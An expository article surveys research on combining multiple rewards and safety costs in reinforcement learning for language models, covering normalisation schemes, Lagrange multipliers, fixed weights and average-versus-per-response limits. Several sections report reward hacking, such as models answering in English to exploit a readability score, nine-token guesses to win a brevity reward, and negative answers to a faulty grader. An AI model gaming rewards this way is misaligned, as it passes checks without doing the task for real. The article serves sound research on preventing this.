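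On programming problems, with a length reward that only correct programs could earn, models trained with GDPO passed 1 to 3 percentage points more test cases than those trained with GRPO on four test sets. When the researchers added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but the GDPO models produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four sets. The researchers also varied the reward weights and gated the length reward to test whether a model gives up accuracy to save length.

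### Scores with unequal spreads

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed standardising each reward before adding them, without GDPO's batch step. They start from how closely each reward tracks the final advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and the GRPO advantage is

standard deviation of reward i / standard deviation of the total

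If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.1. Their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy mostly learns to raise the second reward. Standardising each reward separately before adding them makes both correlations 1/√2, or 0.71. With K uncorrelated rewards standardised this way, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the total.

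The researchers tested this on translation into Japanese and Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more between responses, and GRPO training increased it at the expense of accuracy. A Llama model learned to answer in simple English instead of Japanese, and the Japanese readability formula scored those answers at 0.99. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each trained model's translations to the original model's.

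| Language and model | GRPO (%) | GRPO without division (%) | MO-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0 | 69.6 | 88.8 |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6 | 42.6 | 68.8 |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2 | 28.3 | 71.7 |

MO-GRPO won most often in every row, although the 88.8 per cent is hard to interpret. That model's accuracy and readability scores were almost the same as before training, so the judge must have preferred its translations for some other reason.

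In follow-up tests on the Chinese task, 69 per cent of the Llama model's outputs after GRPO training were not in Chinese, compared with 6 per cent after MO-GRPO. Correcting the faulty reward with a large penalty for the wrong language closed most of the gap between the two methods. GRPO's wrong-language rate fell to 1 per cent, and its win rate rose to 71.5 per cent, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0.

In the other test, they measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those fixed values throughout training. This did almost as well as standardising within each group, and the model did not exploit the readability score in either case. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising group by group. A fixed scale also keeps the trade-off between the rewards constant. But the statistics differ between kinds of text,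 which the researchers report can make training unstable.

Giving opposed rewards equal influence can also keep a policy from learning much. In a test on general instructions, one reward model favoured long answers and a second reward favoured answers close to a reference length. With MO-GRPO, a Llama model's score on the first reward rose only from 5.26 to 5.28, and its score on the second stayed at 0.42. GRPO raised the first to 5.56 but lowered the second to 0.37. The researchers regard staying close to the original model as the best outcome when both rewards matter, but a developer who cared more about the first reward would conclude that training had achieved almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when objectives differ in priority, such as safety and style, or when reward models differ in reliability, and they suggest adding weights after standardisation.

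### The multiplier that reaches the policy

A designer who uses a Lagrange multiplier relies on the policy responding when λ changes. Girgis and colleagues show how sum-then-normalise interferes with this. Let σ_R, σ_C and σ_S be the standard deviations within a group of the reward, the cost and the combined score S = R − λC. The advantage is

A = (S − mean S) / σ_S = ((R − mean R) − λ(C − mean C)) / σ_S

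Now write each score in standardised form, with Z_R = (R − mean R)/σ_R and Z_C = (C − mean C)/σ_C. Substituting gives

A = (σ_R/σ_S) · Z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S) · Z_C

The multiplier on the standardised cost is therefore λσ_C/σ_S instead of λ. The denominator depends on λ too, because

σ_S² = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λ · covariance of R and C

If every response in a group earns the same reward, as in the opening example, σ_S equals λσ_C and the effective multiplier is 1 for any positive λ. The training program can then lower λ almost to zero without weakening the penalty in that group.

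The theorem covers any number of constraints, and all of them share the denominator σ_S. Raising one multiplier changes σ_S by different amounts in different groups, which alters how much each group contributes to the update. Girgis and colleagues argue that, because the denominator is shared, raising one multiplier disturbs the relative weights of the reward and the other constraints. This is not quite right within a single group, where σ_S divides every term equally and leaves the proportions among the other terms unchanged.

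They tested both orders in a simulated 10 × 10 grid, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a random goal. A fifth of the squares are lava, and stepping on one incurs a cost. The agent also has a battery that loses 5 per cent of its charge per step and recharges when the agent stays still. It incurs another cost whenever the charge drops below 10 per cent. They set a limit of 1 per cent on each violation rate and trained for 512,000 episodes, with five random seeds.

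With sum-then-normalise, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. The effective multipliers were larger and much noisier than the learned ones, and at one point the relative importance of the lava cost and the goal reward reversed. With separate normalisation, the violation rates rose towards their limits as the multipliers adjusted, and results varied less between seeds.

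Sum-then-normalise kept lava steps far below the limit, so it met the safety requirement, but its agents reached the goal less often. A second experiment showed this using nine fixed lava weights from 0 to 1. With sum-then-normalise, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, already reduced lava steps nearly to their minimum, so larger weights could barely reduce them further. With separate normalisation, lava steps fell gradually as the weight rose, and agents reached the goal more often across the range of weights.

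A reward given only on reaching the goal is a favourable case for this argument, because it produces many groups in which every agent receives the same reward. The policy was also a small network with two hidden layers, not a language model. Driving and arithmetic tasks gave further support, and those results belong with the other direct comparisons.

Separate normalisation changes the optimisation problem, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. The multiplier λ becomes the penalty per standard deviation of cost instead of per violation, so the policy no longer exactly maximises average R − λ(average C − d). This matters less for an adaptive λ than for a fixed weight, because the program still compares the actual violation rate with the limit and so adjusts λ in the right direction whatever its units.

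### A price that changes from group to group

Sum-then-normalise distorts the stated weight ν if the designer meant it as a share of influence over the update, which separate normalisation preserves. If ν instead means that one point of harm offsets ν points of helpfulness, summing first preserves that rate in every group, and separate normalisation does not.

When each reward is normalised separately, the penalty for a violation depends on how common violations are in the group. The table shows this for a group of eight responses, each with a cost of 0 or 1. The last column compares the penalty with the value of completing a task that half the group completes, with w = 1.

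| Violators | Violator's standardised cost | Gap from a clean response | Price in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | 3.02 | 1.51 |

In a group of 64 with a single violator, the penalty for the violation rises to the equivalent of about four completed tasks. The designer may welcome this for a rare and serious harm, but the penalty for a minor formatting slip also keeps growing as slips become rarer. Normalisation magnifies a grader's mistakes in the same way, so if the grader wrongly flags one of eight harmless responses, that response gets a standardised penalty of 2.65.

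Learned rewards are a further problem because they almost never give two responses exactly the same score. Suppose a reward model scores four equally good answers at 0.499, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.501. Standardising turns these into −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so noise has as much influence as a real difference in quality. Summing the rewards before standardising keeps differences this small negligible, as long as another reward varies much more.

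*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that the small constant ε that programs add to the standard deviation keeps a nearly constant reward stable. This works when the scores are identical or almost identical. But Wang's program used an ε of 0.000001, which would have almost no effect on the four scores above, because their standard deviation is about 700 times larger.

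That paper also describes how summing first amplifies noise when two scores nearly cancel, while separate normalisation does not. Suppose two correct answers earn 1 each but lose 0.98 and 1.00 for length, while two short wrong answers score 0 on both. The totals are 0.02, 0, 0 and 0, which standardise to 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for the others. Normalising the scores separately and then adding them gives about 0.02, −0.02, 0 and 0. Either order can therefore amplify noise, summing first when the total hardly varies and separate normalisation when any single score hardly varies.

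When every response in a group gets the same score, neither order of normalising and summing gives any signal about that score, as with a closed gate. If all eight responses violate a rule, the standardised cost is zero, and multiplying it by a larger Lagrange multiplier still gives zero. When violations are rare, most groups contain none and provide no information about the cost.

### Unsuccessful runs and a different denominator

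Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, reports four failures with separate normalisation in an agent that answers questions by searching over several turns. The agent's five scores were answer accuracy, how well the retrieved text supported the answer, search cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. The book calls the method GDPO (group-decomposed policy optimization), but it is Verma's own variant, not NVIDIA's GDPO.

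The first run standardised the five scores separately and failed. The second used scores for search strategy and became unstable or crashed. The third added a gate and had learned nothing when it ran out of memory at about step 213. The fourth, which scored the marginal value of each search within a budget, had learned nothing by about step 250. An earlier agent trained on a single gated reward kept learning.

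*What Broke & Why* attributes the failure to correlation between the scores, because a good search tends to find better support, give a better answer and cost more. But correlation alone does not make standardised scores cancel, since two rewards that rise together reinforce each other. The conflict arises because the designer wants to lower the cost, and normalising each score separately can make it worse by giving a minor cost as much influence as the answer's accuracy. The book's other explanation, that the extra scores diluted the signal for correct answers, fits this better, and larger weights on accuracy might have helped.

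These runs are weak evidence against the method. Each tried a different variant, one ended because of a hardware limit, and the book gives no measured best score for the first two. The successful agent also used a technique that keeps the policy's choices from becoming too uniform, so the normalisation may not have been the only difference.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) give a less one-sided comparison in *CorrGRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on programming problems with seven rewards, for qualities such as valid syntax, passing every test and running fast. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four test sets.

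| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO and GRPO were nearly tied at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. The researchers were promoting a third method, so they had less reason to favour either.

Their own method, CorrGRPO, keeps the weighted sum of rewards and changes only the divisor. Instead of the total's standard deviation, it uses the square root of the sum of all the correlations between the rewards, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1 and leaving out rewards that do not vary. The relative weights of the rewards therefore stay as the designer set them. In the opening example only the penalty varies, so the divisor is 1 and the advantages are λ/2 and −λ/2. They again scale with the weight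 λ, as they do without any division.

The formula has a weakness when there are only two rewards and they are perfectly negatively correlated. Suppose two correct answers each earn 1 for correctness and lose 0.1 for length, while two wrong answers score 0 on both. The correlations add up to zero but the totals differ, so only ε keeps the denominator above zero, and the advantages become enormous. Ordinary GRPO avoids this because its denominator reaches zero only when all the totals are equal.

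Another way to keep the exchange rate is to divide by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. Wang tried this with the REINFORCE++ algorithm, using the same prediction reward that had made the GRPO agents collapse. This time the policy did not collapse. It finished at 48 per cent success, compared with 55 per cent without the prediction reward, but one run of each is too few to tell whether the gap is due to chance.

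## Whether a fixed weight can reach the wanted trade-off

A fixed-weight penalty cannot reach some trade-offs, whatever value of ν the designer chooses. An example with three possible responses to a single prompt shows this.

| Response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose the designer wants B, a partial answer with moderate cost. Subtracting ν times the cost gives A a score of 0.9 − ν, B a score of 0.4 − 0.5ν and C a score of 0.1. B beats A only if ν is above 1 and beats C only if ν is below 0.6, so no fixed weight makes B the best response. A scores highest when ν is below 0.8, and C does when ν is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, A and C tie at 0.1 while B scores 0.

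A gate avoids this problem. If it passes the reward only when the cost is 0.5 or less, B scores highest at 0.4, while A scores 0 and C scores 0.1. Multiplying the reward by (1 − cost) also favours B, with scores of 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C.

The constrained method does not lead to B either. Under an average-cost limit of 0.5, a policy that always gives B is acceptable and earns a reward of 0.4. But a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time also meets the limit, with an average cost of 0.5, and earns 0.5. That is the highest reward possible within the limit, even though half of the policy's answers are fully harmful.

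### The dent in the curve

On a graph of reward against cost, B lies below the line that joins C to A. At a cost of 0.5, the line is at a reward of 0.5 and B is at 0.4. Choosing the best response for a given ν is like lowering a ruler with slope ν onto the graph until it touches a point. The ruler can rest on A, on C or on both, but it cannot reach B because B is below the line between them.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues for replacing fixed penalties with constraints in deep learning. Its first argument is that a fixed weighted sum can reach only the points of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, which is the curve with its dents bridged by straight lines. The paper adds that a designer cannot check for a dent at the desired limit without knowing the curve there, which requires solving the constrained problem first.

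Their example has one variable, x, between 0 and π/2. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best x is the one where sin x equals ε. For ε = 0.5, that is x = 0.52, where cos x is 0.87.

The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x for a fixed weight c. This curve is concave for any weight, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is far below the limit and cos x is at its maximum.

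Setting c to the correct Lagrange multiplier doesn't help. For ε = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.58, and with that weight the penalised loss is flat at the solution, x = 0.52, because it peaks there. The loss is 1.15 at that point, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at x = π/2, so gradient descent starting on either side moves away from the solution.

Ordinary multiplier updates also fail on this problem. Ramirez and colleagues found the right x at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, only after damping the updates so that λ responded to the current violation as well as to accumulated past violations. They limit their criticism to requirements that are not negotiable, and exclude penalties on the excess over a limit, such as the hinge described earlier.

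### Mixtures fill the dent

In the cosine example, x is a single number. If the solver could instead choose x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 half the time, sin x and cos x would both average 0.5. Lower values of cos x are better here, so this mixture beats the best single x, which gives 0.87. The mixture would not be a solution if x represented the size of a network that must always fit into a phone's memory. It can be one for a language model, because the model's policy is a probability distribution and can give different answers to the same prompt.

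Once policies can randomise, the graph of average reward against average cost has no dents. If one policy always gives A and another always gives C, choosing between them at random reaches every point on the line that joins them. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, and for each point on its upper edge there is a ruler that touches the set there without cutting into it. The slope of the ruler is a weight for which that point is optimal. In the three-response example, the upper edge is

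best average reward = 0.1 + 0.8 × average cost

so the weight is 0.8 for every limit between 0 and 1.

This is easy to see when each response counts as a single action, but less obvious for an agent whose early actions change its later options. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for constrained Markov decision processes, the standard model of such problems (see Eitan Altman's 1999 book). The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each combination of situation and action. Average reward and average cost are both linear in these frequencies, and an older theorem shows that the achievable frequencies form a convex set.

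"Zero duality gap" means that two numbers are equal. One is the best average reward within the limit. The other comes from finding the highest value of

average reward − λ(average cost − limit)

for each λ and then taking the smallest of those values. In the example with a limit of 0.5, the highest value is 0.6 at λ = 0.6, 0.5 at λ = 0.8 and 0.6 again at λ = 1. The smallest is 0.5, which is exactly what the even mixture of A and C earns. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets the limit with room to spare.

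Paternain and colleagues conclude that varying the weights and varying the limits trace out the same Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which neither score can improve without the other getting worse. Their result implies that a suitable weight exists, as long as the designer cares about averages.

Training with the right weight may not end at the right policy. At ν = 0.8, A and C both score 0.1, as does every mixture of the two, so training can end at a policy that always gives A instead of the even mixture.

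Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, base their argument against fixed weights on a tie of this kind. An agent moves between a hub and two outposts. From the hub it must go to one of the outposts, and from an outpost it can stay or return to the hub. It should spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and otherwise as much time as possible at the hub. If it chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it achieves this by spending a third of its time in each place.

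Now give the hub a reward of 1 and each outpost a reward equal to its weight:

- If the weights are equal and below 1, the agent returns to the hub after every visit, which leaves only half its time for the outposts instead of two-thirds.
- If they are equal and above 1, it stays at one outpost for ever.
- If they are unequal, it never visits the outpost with the lower weight.
- If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

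The wanted policy is optimal only in the last case, where it ties with every other policy. So Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not contradict their earlier theorem when they say that no fixed combination of rewards ensures the wanted behaviour.

A Lagrange multiplier has the same difficulty, because at any moment the policy is training on some weighted sum. In the three-response example, suppose the limit is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, λ starts at 0.78, and the policy fully adapts to each new λ. The policy gives A every time, so λ rises to 0.83. It then gives C every time, λ falls back to 0.78, and the cycle repeats. The average cost over the run is 0.5, but whenever the developer stops the run, the resulting policy is either always harmful or always useless.

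Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose training a policy that takes λ as an input and continuing to update λ after deployment. They prove that behaviour over such a run satisfies the constraints in the long term and earns close to the best possible reward. This suits a patrolling robot, but a chatbot run this way could alternate between harmful answers and refusals.

### How a KL penalty breaks the tie

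Most of the systems described so far include a KL penalty, which removes the tie. With a KL coefficient β, the best policy for a given weight gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp((reward − ν × cost) / β)

Each weight therefore has exactly one best policy. The next table applies the formula to the three responses, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces each one with probability 1/3.

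| ν | A | B | C | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 78.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 62.9% | 14.0% | 23.1% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 23.1% | 14.0% | 62.9% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 78.7% | 0.16 | 0.22 |

With the KL penalty, a fixed weight of 0.8 gives an average cost of exactly 0.5, and other weights meet other limits. But no weight raises B's share above 15.5 per cent, so the policy still reaches the chosen average mostly by mixing A with C.

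*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* uses the formula to find the weight before training begins. The researchers sample responses from the reference model, score them for reward and cost, and choose the λ that minimises

β × ln(average of exp((reward − λ(cost − limit)) / β))

where the average inside the logarithm is over the reference model's responses to a prompt. The researchers then average the result over prompts. In the three-response example it is 0.487 at λ = 0.7, 0.476 at 0.8 and 0.487 at 0.9, so the best weight is 0.8. The search needs no further training, because the same scored samples serve for every λ and every limit.

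They tested this on Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. From 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, they computed a weight for each of eight required changes in the average safety score, from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 5.4. They then trained a model with each weight held fixed. The measured changes in safety closely followed the predictions, and the models nearly met their constraints.

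This is direct evidence that a fixed weight can reach a stated average on a language model. Training used preferences generated from the combined score and a loss like that of DPO, so the result may not carry over to a long PPO or GRPO run that moves further from the reference model. The prediction also depends on the reference model's samples. When β is small, a few high-scoring responses dominate the average inside the logarithm, and 128 samples may not include them.

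*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that the average cost of the best policy never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the right λ. The average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β.

Dividing by β makes the policy very sensitive to the weight when the KL penalty is weak. If the designer in the example sets ν to 0.81 instead of 0.80, the average cost drops from 0.50 to 0.48 with β at 0.1, to 0.27 with β at 0.01, and almost to zero with β at 0.001. The Anthropic researchers mentioned earlier used a coefficient of 0.001, though on a different reward scale, and many recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty at all. In these cases, the argument that each weight has its own policy is of little practical use on any single prompt.

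Training on many prompts softens this. The weight at which A and C tie differs between prompts, so as ν rises, the policy switches from harmful answers to refusals on one prompt after another, and the overall average falls in small steps. A fixed weight can then come close to most averages even if the policy never randomises. But the harmful answers that remain are on the prompts where they gain the most reward over a refusal, and these may well be the prompts where a capable answer is most dangerous.

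### Finding the weight in practice

A suitable weight may exist even if the designer doesn't know its value. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest raised it to 75 per cent or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 of them brought the average to the target.

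The multiplier runs also had higher accuracy, reaching 84 per cent at the required level, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a good weight between 1 and 2.15, the values on either side of the jump. In another of their examples, where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, a search by repeated halving took seven training runs to find an acceptable weight.

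Seven runs take little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a large language model. In their tests, updating a multiplier added only 2 to 5 per cent to the time of a single run. They also point out that a limit has the same units as the quantity it limits, so a designer can state it in advance and others can check whether the model meets it. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement just as much as raising a limit does, but it can look like routine tuning.

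The convexity argument applies to policies, but training adjusts a network's parameters. Paternain and colleagues show that this makes little difference if the network can represent nearly any policy and training comes close to the best policy for each weight. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge 99 per cent of the time. When they computed the best policy exactly for each λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. With one gradient step per update, the gap closed more slowly. When they made the agent treat each large block of the map as a single location, it failed to learn a successful route.

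A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can represent mixtures easily. Training is less certain to find the best policy, because PPO and GRPO improve the policy in small steps from wherever it starts. A developer can also lose the mixture after training by having the model always output its most likely token. A policy that gives A 51 per cent of the time and C 49 per cent could then give A every time.

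### Automatic updates against the best fixed λ

If training always found the best policy for each weight, a changing multiplier could not beat the right fixed weight, because both would end on the same front. Comparing the two in an experiment can therefore show whether the path of training matters. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares them on simulated robots, at a much larger scale than the Safe RLHF paper, which tested seven fixed weights.

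They trained agents with PPO using 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, and plotted the final reward and cost against λ. For a given limit, they took the best fixed weight to be the value at which the cost curve crossed the limit. They compared it with two automatic updates, the ordinary rule and the one from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). That paper attributed the usual swings in λ to the ordinary rule only accumulating past violations, and added terms for the current violation and its rate of change.

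The first version of the study covered four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. Ordinary updates of λ matched the best fixed weight on two of the tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the very different course training takes when λ changes. In their set-up, λ started at 0.001, so the agents could learn the task with almost no penalty before the cost began to matter, which may explain part of the advantage.

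A 2026 revision extended the study to eight tasks, with two limits each, and 2,480 training runs. The table shows how often each method achieved the most reward among those whose average cost met the limit.

| Method | Best in |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier updates | 7 of 16 settings |
| PID updates | 6 of 16 settings |
| Best fixed λ | 2 of 16 settings |
| None met the limit | 1 of 16 settings |

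The count favours automatic updates, but the fixed weights were probably not the best available. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, the supposedly optimal weight produced an average cost of only 4.75. On the four robot running tasks, it produced costs between 0.5 and 6.3 at the same limit, while the automatic methods ended between 17 and 30. An agent that uses a fifth of its allowance or less usually gives up reward, and a slightly smaller weight might have recovered some of it.

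Spoor and colleagues read each weight off a smoothed curve, averaged over ten runs that varied a great deal. A developer searching for a weight would face the same noise, so the result fairly reflects how hard the search is. It is weaker evidence of how well a fixed weight performs once found.

The study also rescaled the updates so that reward and cost had equal influence when λ was 1. A fixed λ therefore fixed the cost's share of each update, but the amount of reward that offset one unit of cost could still drift during training, as it does when the two are normalised separately.

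The curves suggest that training did not always find the best policy. On two of the tasks, reward rose slightly over a small range as λ increased, which could not happen if every run had found the best policy for its fixed λ. Spoor and colleagues suggest that smoothing over noisy runs may have caused this rise. They also found that the weight needed to meet a given limit differed widely between tasks, so the weight for one task was a poor guide to the weight for another.

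Neither kind of automatic update was consistently better. The researchers tried only one PID configuration, which omitted the derivative term. They also note that a method that meets the limit on average can still break it in individual runs.

### An average limit and a limit on every response

The even mixture of A and C meets a limit of 0.5 on average cost, although half of its answers have a cost of 1. Dai and colleagues accepted this kind of outcome when they replaced a constraint on every response with a constraint on the average. The change makes the problem convex, which justifies the multiplier in theory, but it also lets safe answers offset harmful ones.

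Safe RLHF's cost scale makes such offsetting easier, because harmless responses have negative costs. With an average limit of 0, three responses at −2 offset one at 6. If costs cannot fall below zero, safe responses cannot offset a positive cost under that limit, so it becomes a limit on practically every response. Any higher limit allows some responses with positive costs. At an average limit of 0.05, the policy in the example could still give A one time in twenty.

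Whether the mixture is worse than B depends on what the scores mean. If A does twice as much harm as B, the mixture, which gives A half the time, does the same total harm as always giving B and is more useful, so the designer has little reason to prefer B. If A is much more than twice as bad, the cost score is wrong. If A is four times as bad, for example, squaring the costs corrects the score. The costs become 1, 0.25 and 0, and any fixed weight between 0.67 and 1.2 makes B the best response.

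So the dent in the original graph comes from the cost scale. In this example, a fixed weight can select B on any scale that gives A more than about 2.7 times the cost of B. A designer who finds that no weight gives the wanted behaviour could check the cost scores before adding a multiplier, because the multiplier would use the same scores and favour the same mixture.

Averages can also hide large differences between episodes. *Saute RL* (2022), which presents a method for keeping nearly every episode within its limit, reports the distribution of safety costs for a simulated car driving to a goal.

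| Method | Mean cost | Exceeded in 10% of episodes | Exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID multiplier had a lower mean cost than the ordinary one, but its worst episodes were worse. A developer who compared only the means would have chosen it as the safer option.

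*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that a measured average cost may be low by luck. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains separate reward and cost models, as Safe RLHF does. It then tests the finished language model on held-out data and releases it only if it meets the safety constraint with high probability. The paper reports that its models were more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF's, according to learned scores and GPT.

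Under a standard bound, a developer with 1,000 independent costs between 0 and 1 needs a measured average of about 0.46 or less to be 95 per cent confident that the true average is at most 0.5. But a policy that gives A 40 per cent of the time and C otherwise would nearly always pass this test. The test covers only the average cost, so to limit the share of harmful answers the developer has to test that share directly.

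*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a 2026 method called RAD, which replaces the limit on average cost with a stochastic dominance constraint on the whole distribution of costs. In the simplest form of dominance, the developer picks a benchmark distribution and requires that the policy's cost exceed any given level no more often than the benchmark's does.

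Suppose the benchmark is the uniform reference model, which gives A, B and C each a third of the time. The even mixture of A and C has the same average cost but fails because it gives A half the time. The next table compares the best policies under several requirements, without a KL penalty.

| Requirement | Best policy | Average reward | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.5 | Half A, half C | 0.50 | 50% |
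| Dominance over the uniform reference | A third each | 0.47 | 33% |
| Average squared cost at most 0.25 | Always B | 0.40 | 0% |
| Cost at most 0.5 on every response | Always B | 0.40 | 0% |

Dominance prevents the policy from being more harmful than the benchmark at any level of cost, but it allows the policy to be as harmful as the benchmark. To rule out A completely, the developer would need a benchmark that never gives A.

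## Whether the model gives up the task to avoid the penalty

When a reward adds correctness and brevity, a policy can raise its total by improving brevity alone. Even a policy that can't solve a hard problem can write a shorter answer. Advocates of gates consider this shortcut the main reason not to add the two rewards. Defenders of sums can reply that the shortcut isn't worthwhile if the weight on brevity is small enough. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to shorten responses.

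Suppose a policy can reason at length and be right with probability p, or guess at once and be right with probability g. A correct answer earns 1, and a short answer earns a bonus of λ, right or wrong. Reasoning earns p on average and guessing earns g + λ, so guessing earns more whenever λ exceeds p − g. If reasoning succeeds 30 per cent of the time and guessing 10 per cent, reasoning earns more as long as λ is below 0.2. On a harder problem, where reasoning succeeds only 12 per cent of the time and guessing still succeeds 10 per cent, λ must be below 0.02.

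Now suppose a gate gives the brevity reward only to correct answers. Guessing then earns g(1 + λ), which is 0.2 for λ = 1. That is less than the 0.3 from reasoning on the easier problem, but more than the 0.12 from reasoning on the harder one. A gate therefore reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't always remove it.

### Nine-token answers

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Before training, the models wrote nearly 500 tokens on average. When the researchers added the two rewards with equal weight, both models ended up writing about nine, just enough for a guess in an answer box. For example, when asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, while the model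 trained on the summed rewards answered 1 in eight tokens.

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in at least one of four attempts, and its average response length in tokens.

| Reward | 1.7B, solved | 1.7B, tokens | 4B, solved | 4B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 14.0 | 479 | 7.6 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 328 | 63.4 | 310 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 9 | 22.0 | 9 |
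| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 20.2 | 40 | 21.3 | 9 |
| 1 if correct and short, otherwise 0 | 14.2 | 9 | 21.9 | 9 |
| 1 if correct and short, 0.5 if correct and long, otherwise 0 | 45.3 | 220 | 58.1 | 175 |

The last two rows both use gates, and neither rewards a short wrong answer. The first also gives no reward for a long correct answer, so a policy that can rarely reason within 200 tokens gets the most reward by guessing. The second, called trust-anchored gating, keeps half the reward for a long correct answer, and the models trained with it went on solving problems. So it matters which score controls the gate, and how much reward a response keeps when it meets only the harder requirement.

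Li, Woo and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that adding two rewards with equal weight favours the easier one. In their example, one action is always short and is right 10 per cent of the time, while the other is short 10 per cent of the time and right 91 per cent. The first action has an average total reward of 1.10 and the second 1.01, so training converges on the first even if the policy starts out preferring the second. The theorem covers only rules that treat the two rewards alike. In the same example, with correctness weighted at 1, any brevity weight below 0.9 would give the second action the higher average total.

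Their tests of smaller weights are therefore more relevant to the dispute. One experiment replaced brevity with a reward for giving a negative number as the final answer, to imitate a faulty grader. With weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for this reward, every run on the 1.7B model ended with almost all answers negative and 2 to 3 per cent correct, compared with 31 per cent when only correctness was rewarded. At a weight of 0.1, however, the 4B model still solved 61.6 per cent of problems within four attempts, close to the 63.4 per cent it solved when only correctness was rewarded.

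The researchers attribute the failures at low weights to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies a small reward when every response fails, as in the ALFWorld runs described earlier. They also trained without that division, but with equal weights, so their main results don't show whether removing it makes a small weight safe. The ALFWorld agents trained with a small weight and no division did not collapse.

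*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a slower version of the same failure in a model that suggests search queries. A short response may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Under a fixed length penalty, the model at first gave good direct answers with little visible reasoning. As training continued, it lost the reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its suggestions based on the input.

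### How length enters the advantage

In March 2026, Li, Lou and colleagues proposed Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which multiplies the task reward by a length score. Let R be the task reward and S a score between 0 and 1 that rises as a response gets shorter. For a sum, the difference between a response's total and the group mean is

(R − mean R) + λ(S − mean S)

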